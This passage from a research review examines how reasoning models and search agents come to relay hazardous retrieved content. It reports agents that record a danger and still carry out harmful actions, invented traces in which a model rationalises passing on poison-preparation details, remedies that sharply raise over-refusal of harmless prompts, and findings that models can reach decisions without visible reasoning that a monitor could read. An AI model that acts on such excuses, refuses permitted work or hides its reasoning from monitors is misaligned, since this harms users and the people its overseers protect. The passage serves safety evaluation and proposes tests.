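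If the model has already noticed the risk, retraining its whole way of reasoning is wasteful. Mao and colleagues propose Chain-of-Guardrail, which changes only the later steps. One version, Safety Recomposition, keeps the sentences where the model notices the risk and rewrites the analysis and the decision. The other, Safety Backtrack, keeps the whole flawed trace and adds a passage where the model finds and corrects the error. In both versions, the original model writes the new text, guided by the type of failure, and then trains on the result.

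The table gives results for Qwen3-32B, averaged over five safety tests and four tests of mathematics, science and code. SafeKey is another safety training method for reasoning models.

| Training | Harmful compliance | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 85.8 |
| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 77.0 |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0 |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9% | 83.6 |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1% | 84.9 |

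Both versions were about as safe as SafeKey or safer, and they kept nearly all of the model's reasoning ability.

Safety Backtrack depends on a mask that excludes the flawed reasoning from training, much as MOSAIC's mask excludes tool results. The model sees the flawed reasoning as context but learns only the correction. Removing the mask for Qwen3-8B raised harmful compliance on WildJailbreak from 8.0% to 22.4%, presumably because the model then learned the flawed reasoning too.

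A search agent could learn from examples with the same structure, each containing a hazardous page, an excuse for relaying it, and a correction that leaves out the dangerous part. The existing examples would not teach this, because they all begin with harmful requests and the correct response is to refuse. None of the tests in the table measures over-refusal.

In and colleagues leave models less room to justify a harmful answer by training them to restate the problem, assess in one sentence whether the request is harmful, and, if it is, refuse without further deliberation. The training took only 1,000 examples, 900 of them harmful. In the poisoning example, however, the request passes this check, so the model is meant to go on and solve the problem.

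### What a retrieved page changes

The closest evidence about harmless requests comes from agents that operate a computer. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks in which the instruction and each screen are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. In one, the agent must book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and another records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

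In the four models tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning cut the share of tasks that ended in the harmful booking or other action from between 71% and 92% to between 18% and 52%. But in many of the harmful runs that remained, the agent had written down the conflict before going ahead, from 50% of them for GLM-5.3-Flash to more than 80% for a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. One agent wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, called this "a potential safety issue", and confirmed the scan.

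The Claude and GPT models did much better, causing harm in at most 3.6% of runs, though three of the five configurations did so partly by leaving much of the harmless work undone.

Unlike chat models, these agents seldom warned users about the harm. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in only about 3% of its harmful runs. Zhou and colleagues did not classify the agents' reasons for continuing, so some may have rationalised it and others may simply have carried on. Chen and colleagues found signs of the latter in deep research agents, which appeared to recognise harm but did not refuse. The agents Zhou and colleagues studied also do harm by acting, whereas search agents do harm through what they write.

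No comparable study covers relaying, so any account of what retrieval adds to rationalisation there is partly inference. One difference is that a common excuse, the user's harmless motive, becomes true. A model that decides a would-be thief must be a security tester has invented a motive, whereas the user in the poisoning example does want a history. That still doesn't justify passing on the preparation details, because the policy forbids them whatever the user wants. A monitor that checks for unsupported guesses about the user would not flag this reasoning.

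The model can also cite facts about the retrieved page as reasons to pass it on. Four such arguments are easy to foresee, and each resembles a sound one.

### Four excuses and the arguments behind them

*The page is already public.* Public availability does sometimes lower the harm of repeating something. Let $q$ be the probability that a reader who wanted a detail would have found it without the model, and $h$ the expected harm once the reader has it. Relaying the detail then adds

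$$\Delta = (1-q)\,h$$

The name of the poison appears in every account of the case, so $q$ is close to 1 and repeating it adds almost no risk. The preparation details are on a page that turned up only on the third search, perhaps deep in a court archive, so $q$ may be small. The excuse treats $q$ as 1 for anything public. It applies to every page the search tool returns, since the tool can return only public pages, so it can't be used to separate safe pages from dangerous ones. The sound argument needs some evidence of how easily people find this particular detail, and if $h$ is large enough, even a small $1-q$ makes repeating it unjustified. Neither Yong and Bach nor Mao and colleagues list public availability among their kinds of excuse, and it is a conjecture that models use it to justify relaying a page.

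*The source is reputable.* A good newspaper or archive is more likely to be accurate, and its editors may have removed dangerous details before publication, in which case the model can rely somewhat on their judgment. But the page in the example still contains the details, perhaps because somebody judged them acceptable for a purpose such as preserving a trial record. The source's reputation is then evidence only that the method is correct, which makes the method more dangerous to relay. Reputation can support relaying the material only if the source is known for handling hazardous detail carefully, not just for accuracy. This excuse is also a conjecture, though system design could encourage it. The reference guard in DeepResearchGuard, for example, scores sources for authority, and a court archive would score well.

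*The page carries its own warnings.* A warning can make an answer safer when the danger is an accident, such as mixing the wrong household chemicals. It does little against deliberate misuse, because a reader who wants to poison somebody learns from it that the method works. The model can also relay the warning without the method, by stating that the substance is lethal but not how to make it.

It is a conjecture that a model would cite a page's warning as permission to relay the rest, and the evidence is indirect. Most of the overridden judgments that Mao and colleagues found involved a warning that the model planned to write, not one it had read. Nawal and colleagues found that pages with warnings made some models more harmful, but did not show that those models reasoned from the warnings. In *SEAM*, a sentence stating the danger was much less effective on screen than in the user's instruction.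 Two DeepSeek models, each run with and without reasoning, went ahead in 7% to 58% of runs when the sentence was in an email and in 1% to 17% when the user gave it.

The excuse that the task is only to summarise has the most evidence behind it, though the evidence comes from answers and not from chains of thought. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts together with nine harmless tasks, such as translating, polishing or summarising. Translation produced harmful responses most often, 51.2% of the time on average. Tasks that depend mainly on the supplied text, including summarising, produced them more often than tasks that draw on the model's own knowledge. For a typical text, Qwen3 gave harmful responses in about four of the nine tasks, and Llama 3 in about 0.2. Telling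 the models to make a safety check substantially reduced harmful responses.

Whether these responses are failures depends on the policy. Chu and colleagues compare the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to turn down material that could harm the public. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, however, the permission for text that the user has pasted in would cover the translations and summaries. The excuse is sound where that permission applies, but the permission does not extend to pages that the model fetched. A summary can also do more harm than the original if it picks the working steps out of a long document, or less if it drops them. The justification therefore depends on who supplied the text and which details the response keeps.

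### Two traces for the poisoning example

The two traces below are invented. Both begin just after the model has read the third page. In the first, the model tests the page against the policy.

| Reasoning | Comment |
|---|---|
| "Most of this page is about the investigation, but two paragraphs explain how the poison was prepared." | Locates the new material that needs a judgment |
| "The policy rules out detailed steps for harming people, and a historical question is no exception." | Recalls the rule before deciding anything |
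| "The name of the poison is fine. These paragraphs are different, because someone could follow them." | Applies the rule to each part, with different results |
| "The other two pages don't have this, so including it would give the user something new." | Considers what the answer would add |
| "The history works without it. I'll leave those paragraphs out and cover the trial." | Acts on the judgment and finishes the task |

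The second trace rationalises.

| Reasoning | Comment |
|---|---|
| "This page describes how the poison was prepared, which could be dangerous." | Recognises the harm, so this is not a failure to see it |
| "But it's from a public court archive, so anyone can read it." | Never considers how likely a reader is to find it |
| "The archive is reliable, and the page says the substance is deadly." | True, but neither fact makes the steps harder to follow |
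| "The user just wants the history, and I'm only summarising what happened." | Also true, and irrelevant to what the policy forbids |
| "I'll include the preparation and add that nobody should try it." | Treats a warning as a substitute for leaving the details out |

The second trace is recognisably flawed because it never mentions the policy and, after the first sentence, raises only considerations that favour including the details. Checking its factual claims one by one would not reveal the problem, because they could all be correct and the trace opens with much the same observation as the first.

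If the archive page gave only the name of the poison, the first trace would have nothing to leave out, because its conclusion depends on what the two paragraphs contain. The second trace's remarks about the archive, the warning and the user would not change, because none of them depends on whether the page contains a recipe.

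## Testing whether the safety reasoning changes the answer

A model can write a sound safety check that has no effect on its answer. To find out whether a check matters, researchers have to change the reasoning or the material it is about and see whether the answer changes. Several groups have done this with harmful and harmless requests, but without retrieval. For most requests, the outcome seems to depend little on the later reasoning, though there are important exceptions.

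### A prediction from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They used 2,500 adversarially worded harmful prompts and up to 6,750 harmless ones, mostly of kinds that tend to provoke refusals. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labelled it as one.

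The researchers then trained a probe to predict whether the model would refuse or comply, using the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. They measured the probe by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen refusal as more likely to be a refusal than a randomly chosen compliant answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Its yes-or-no predictions were 76% to 88% accurate, averaged over the two outcomes.

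The first word itself barely predicts whether the model will refuse. A probe that used only the text of that token scored 0.50 to 0.60. *First Token Matters* (2026) suggests this is because reasoning tends to open with words such as "Okay" whether or not the model later refuses. The signal is weak through most of the prompt and rises sharply near the end.

Being able to predict a model's decision from its internal state doesn't show that the model has already decided. A state that records how dangerous a request looks would also predict the verdict of a model that went on to deliberate carefully, since careful deliberation usually ends in refusing dangerous requests. An early decision can also be correct, such as settling on refusal at the first token when someone plainly asks for help with a murder. Ri and colleagues accept this point, so they tested whether later reasoning can change the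 outcome.

### How much the later reasoning changes

For each prompt, they sampled eight chains of thought and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each cut. If $q$ is the share of those answers that refuse, the continuation variance is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[4q(1-q)\big]$$

averaged over the chains of thought. It is 0 when all the answers from a cut agree ($q = 1$ or $q = 0$), 0.36 when nine in ten refuse, and 1 when they split evenly. Answers decided by a fair coin would average slightly less than 1, because eight flips often split unevenly:

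$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{8}\right) = 0.875$$

The variance for all four models was already below 0.2 at the first cut and fell further at later cuts. The researchers conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning.

An average of 0.2 could arise in two ways. Every cut might be nearly settled, with about one answer in 16 differing from the rest. Or about 23% of the cuts might be evenly split and the rest completely settled, in which case the later reasoning could still matter a great deal for the evenly split cuts.

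The measure also compares only answers from the same cut. Suppose a model always refused when cut at 20% and always complied when cut at 80%. The variance would be zero at both points, even though the reasoning in between reversed the outcome. This matters if the models answered immediately after each cut, as the description of the method suggests.

A comparison with reasoning switched off avoids this problem. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The changes did not make any model better overall. With reasoning on, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both. Forcing the models to reason for longer than they normally would made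 little further difference.

Chains of thought sometimes appear to change direction, for example when a model raises a concern and then decides to help. To test these moments, three other models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. The researchers sampled 100 answers from just before each change of direction and 100 from just after, and computed

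$$\Delta = s\,(q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}})$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a turn towards refusal and $-1$ for a turn towards compliance. A positive $\Delta$ means that the answers moved the way the text did.

Only 15% to 34% of the chains of thought contained an apparent change of mind. About 74% of these changes came when the outcome was already settled, meaning that at least 95% of the answers from that point agreed. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect. Those that did have an effect moved in the expected direction 87% to 98% of the time, so some changes of mind are real.

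The share of empty changes may be somewhat overestimated. All three labelling models agreed on only 64.4% of sampled sentences, and a wrong label can lead to a change of mind being counted where there was none. The test would also miss smaller effects, because with 100 answers on each side, a shift must be about 14 percentage points to be significant when the answers are evenly split.

### Remedies that mostly add refusals

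Ri and colleagues also tested nine existing methods for making reasoning models safer. None lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any of the four models. The table shows results for two of these methods, with harmful compliance first and over-refusal second.

| Model | No remedy | Periodic self-check | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% | 41.0% / 45.5% |
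| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 39.2% / 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 35.8% / 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% / 44.9% | 29.8% / 42.7% | 71.7% / 14.8% |

The periodic self-check resembles a re-check in a search agent. It interrupts the reasoning every 32 tokens to ask the model whether the text it has just written is harmful, and if so, the model discards that text and tries again. This changed nothing in Qwen3-8B, and in Phi-4-Reasoning it added more refusals of harmless prompts than of harmful ones. But the model was checking its own text about a request it had already read, while a search agent's re-check has new material to consider.

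STAR-1 made gpt-oss-20b much less safe. The researchers kept the original training settings for every model, and gpt-oss-20b had already been trained with deliberative alignment, so STAR-1's 1,000 examples may have displaced better training. The over-refusal figures are far higher than ordinary users would see, because most of the harmless prompts come from sets built to provoke refusals. Without any remedy, gpt-oss-20b refused 58.1% of prompts in one of these sets but only 3.0% in another.

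### Requests that could go either way

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that the chain of thought had more influence. They gave four open models 1,946 prompts, including borderline ones, and sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. If a model decides before it starts to reason, answers that share a chain of thought should vary as much as answers from different ones. Fixing the chain of thought considerably reduced the variation in all four models, and made the outcome almost certain for gpt-oss-20b.

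If the same prompt leads to different outcomes, but fixing the chain of thought removes the variation, that is good evidence that the chain of thought determines the outcome. A language model's internal state depends only on the text so far, so the difference must come from the tokens the model sampled. Since fixing the chain of thought removes that difference, the deciding tokens were in the chain of thought.

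Safety reasoning may not amount to deliberation even when it changes the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the chain of thought and had two of the tested models continue from successive sentences of that reasoning. In a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 out of 1. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome emerged more gradually, as it would if the model were weighing the request. The researchers suggest that a model trained to imitate another's reasoning may learn its form without its full function, though the two models also differ in size.

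The two studies are compatible. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, most of which probably pushed each model clearly toward one outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues focused on prompts that could lead to either outcome. A probe at the first token can't do well on those prompts, because the same prompt and opening word lead to both outcomes. Reasoning may therefore matter mainly when the request leaves the decision open. That would also fit Fu and colleagues' finding that higher effort made gpt-oss-20b much safer when it had to infer the harm.

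A model can also judge correctly early on and then fail to act on that judgment in its answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes poorly aligned reasoning models whose internal refusal signal persists through the reasoning and then drops sharply just before the answer. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. A test therefore has to examine the answer, even when the model's early state and its reasoning both point to a refusal.

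### What a new page might change

None of these experiments included retrieval, and Ri and colleagues note that they did not test multi-turn conversations either. In the poisoning example, the early decision to allow the request is correct, so its timing is not a problem. But the model also needs to be able to make a new decision after reading the third page.

The results support opposite guesses about whether a search agent would judge a retrieved page afresh. The signal that predicts refusal appears as the model finishes reading its input, and a retrieved page is new input, so the model might form a fresh judgment before it writes any of $r_4$. That judgment would be useful even if the re-check itself added nothing. However, the models tended to complete whatever their reasoning had started, so a search agent's earlier judgments are more likely to bias its re-check.

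These studies also measured a different outcome. They sorted answers into refusals and compliance, whereas the right answer in the poisoning example complies with the request and leaves out the preparation details. A model could consistently write the history but vary in what it includes, so a developer would learn little about relaying from low continuation variance for refusal.

### A proposal for a page-swap test

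The following test is a proposal, not a published experiment. It would keep the request fixed and change one page:

1. Take a harmless request that leads to a hazardous page, and record the search up to the moment the page arrives. Every run starts from this record, so a change to the re-check can't affect which pages the model finds.
2. Prepare a matched harmless version of the page. It has the same subject, source, length and historical facts, but an equally specific harmless procedure replaces the dangerous one. In the poisoning example, this could be the way the court preserved its exhibits.
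3. Run the model on both versions with re-checks on, off and cut short.
4. Score every answer for relaying, over-refusal and usefulness.

Researchers have used similar designs, including Yang and colleagues in the matched tasks of AGENTBOUNDARY. *SafeSearch: Automated Red-Teaming of LLM-Based Search Agents* (2025), a different paper from Zhan and colleagues' *SafeSearch*, describes adding one unreliable website to authentic search results and judging safety and helpfulness separately.

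A harmless version of the hazardous page is a better comparison than no page, because removing the page, though simpler, also shortens the context. *IG-Search* (2026) compares several ways of replacing retrieved documents to measure how much a search contributed. Training with an empty replacement gave the lowest accuracy, 0.403 compared with 0.430 for random documents, which the researchers attribute to the difference in length. The harmless version should also stay on the same subject, because *RAG-Safety-Bench* and experiments by Nawal and colleagues show that related pages can change a model's answers even without the dangerous content.

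With re-checks off, the model should still plan its answer after reading the page, but without judging whether the page is safe to relay. If it skipped the planning too, the test couldn't separate the effect of removing the re-check from the effect of removing all reasoning at that point. The model might still consider safety while planning, so the developer should count how often it does.

The developer can cut a re-check short by stopping it after the first fifth and having the model answer immediately. Cutting the model's own text is better than inserting a check someone else wrote. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that artificial edits to a chain of thought had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling from the model. The developer can also sample several answers from each cut and compute the continuation variance, with $q$ as the share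 of answers that relay the details.

The comparison between the three settings would then show which part of the re-check matters.

| Relaying with the hazardous page | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Equal in all three settings | The re-check has no effect |
| Lower with the full re-check and equally low when it is cut short | The opening of the re-check is enough |
| Lower with the full re-check, but not when it is cut short | The later reasoning changes the answer |

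The harmless version of the page provides two further controls. If the model gives the preparation details even after reading that version, they came from its memory or another page. If the re-check makes the model omit the harmless procedure as often as the dangerous one, the re-check is only making answers less detailed.

### A worked result

Suppose that a developer runs 200 separate tasks with re-checks off and another 200 with them on, all with hazardous pages. These figures are invented. The model relays dangerous details in 60 of the tasks without re-checks (30%) and in 36 of those with them (18%), a drop of 12 points. The standard error of the difference is

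$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200} + \frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

and 1.96 times this is about 8 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 4 to 20 points. The re-check very probably helps, but the developer can't tell whether it prevents an eighth of the relaying or two thirds of it.

This calculation holds only if the tasks are separate. If the developer ran 25 tasks eight times each, runs of the same task would tend to have similar results. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 200 runs would provide about as much information as 44 separate tasks, and the interval would widen to between −6 and 30 points.

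Running the same 200 tasks in both settings is more efficient. Suppose 30 tasks led to relaying both with and without re-checks, 30 only without them, and 6 only with them. The totals are still 60 without re-checks and 36 with them, but the interval narrows to about 6 to 18 points because differences between tasks no longer add noise.

Now suppose the model relays the details in 20% of tasks when the re-check is cut short. That looks nearly as good as the 18% for the full re-check, but with 200 separate tasks in each setting, the interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 10 points. A test this small can easily make the later reasoning look useless when it isn't. The developer would need about 1,300 tasks in each setting to estimate the difference to within 3 points either way.

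The effect on over-refusal in harmless tasks is just as hard to measure. If over-refusal with the harmless pages rose from 2% to 5%, the interval for the increase would run from about −1 to 7 points. But a real increase of 3 points could matter more than the drop in relaying, because hazardous pages are probably rare. If one task in 100 involves such a page, then over 10,000 tasks the re-check would prevent 12 cases of relaying and cause 297 needless refusals. Whether the re-check is worthwhile depends on how much harm the relayed details could do.

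### Errors in judging the answers

A judge model will probably score most of the answers, and it will make mistakes. Let $p$ be the true rate of relaying, $a$ the share of real cases that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

$$\hat{p} = a\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If $a$ and $f$ are the same in both settings, the measured difference is $(a - f)$ times the true one, so errors of this kind make the effect look smaller but can't create one. With $a = 0.90$ and $f = 0.05$, a measured drop of 12 points would mean a true drop of about 14.

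Errors that depend on the setting are more dangerous. After a re-check, the model might write that it has left out the preparation details even when some remain, and the judge might fail to detect them as a result. Suppose that this lowers $a$ from 0.90 to 0.70 with re-checks on, while the true rate stays at 30% in both settings. The judge would measure 30.5% without re-checks and 24.5% with them, a false drop of 6 points.

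The judge should therefore see only the answer and a list of the dangerous details, and check for each detail separately. People should also review a sample of answers from every setting. In AGENTBOUNDARY, human and automatic scores on a scale from 0 to 3 differed by at most one point in 91.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 96.7% for the risk of tool calls. That is reassuring, but a one-point difference can move an answer from fail to pass.

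A judge can also mistake a careful answer for a refusal. When Zhan and colleagues measured over-refusal in their search agents, the judge labelled one response a refusal even though it offered safe alternatives that would still achieve what the user wanted. Answers to the poisoning example would often look similar, giving a full history and a sentence explaining what the model left out.

When Ri and colleagues used models as judges to label 500 chains of thought, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to label 9.4% of them, almost all from harmful prompts. If a developer dropped such cases, the results would omit many of the most dangerous answers.

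### Refusing, or failing to find an answer

A model may leave dangerous details out of an answer because it judged them unsafe, missed the paragraph containing them, or ran out of room. If an answer lacks a history, the model may have refused to give one or its search may have failed. The developer needs to tell these cases apart.

| Outcome | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Relayed | The answer contains at least one of the listed dangerous details |
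| Withheld | The answer gives the history without those details, and other evidence shows that the model read the passage |
| Over-refused | The model declines the history or stops, although it had enough safe material to write it |
| Failed | The model tries to answer but misses or misreads the material |

Yang and colleagues apply a similar rule to agents. They count a failed task as over-refusal only if the agent could still have completed it safely and the trajectory shows that the agent misjudged whether the task was safe or what it was permitted to do. They attribute other failures to lack of ability.

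When the model withholds a detail, the developer can check whether it read the passage by giving a separate copy of the model the same context and asking about a harmless fact in the same paragraph. The developer can also measure how often the model includes the harmless procedure from the matched page. If that rate barely changes when re-checks are turned on, say from 35% to 33% of answers, while the rate for the dangerous procedure drops from 30% to 18%, carelessness is unlikely to explain the drop.

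Usefulness needs its own score, because a history that only names the poison would count as neither relaying nor over-refusal. The judge could check each answer for the same ten historical facts, all present in both versions of the page. A good re-check would barely change this score.

### What the reasoning text can add

The page-swap test measures the effect of a re-check without assuming that the chain of thought is complete or accurate. This is useful because the text alone is not a reliable guide to what a model has considered. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This trend may well continue, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models are better at reasoning without writing out the steps.

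The reasoning text can still help explain a result. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes tests that make one controlled change to an agent's environment and check whether a monitor can find the reason for the agent's new behaviour in its chain of thought. The page swap is one such change, so a developer could give a monitor the reasoning from both versions and ask why only one answer left out a procedure.

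If the model withholds the dangerous details but its reasoning never mentions them, the answer is still safe, but a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the decision. It could miss a decision to relay them in the same way. Deleting a suspicious sentence and watching for a change would not reliably reveal such decisions either. Macar and colleagues found that a hint could influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, and that the influence built up gradually and persisted after they removed the hint. A hazardous page might do the same, so the developer should swap it before the model starts its re-check, not halfway through.
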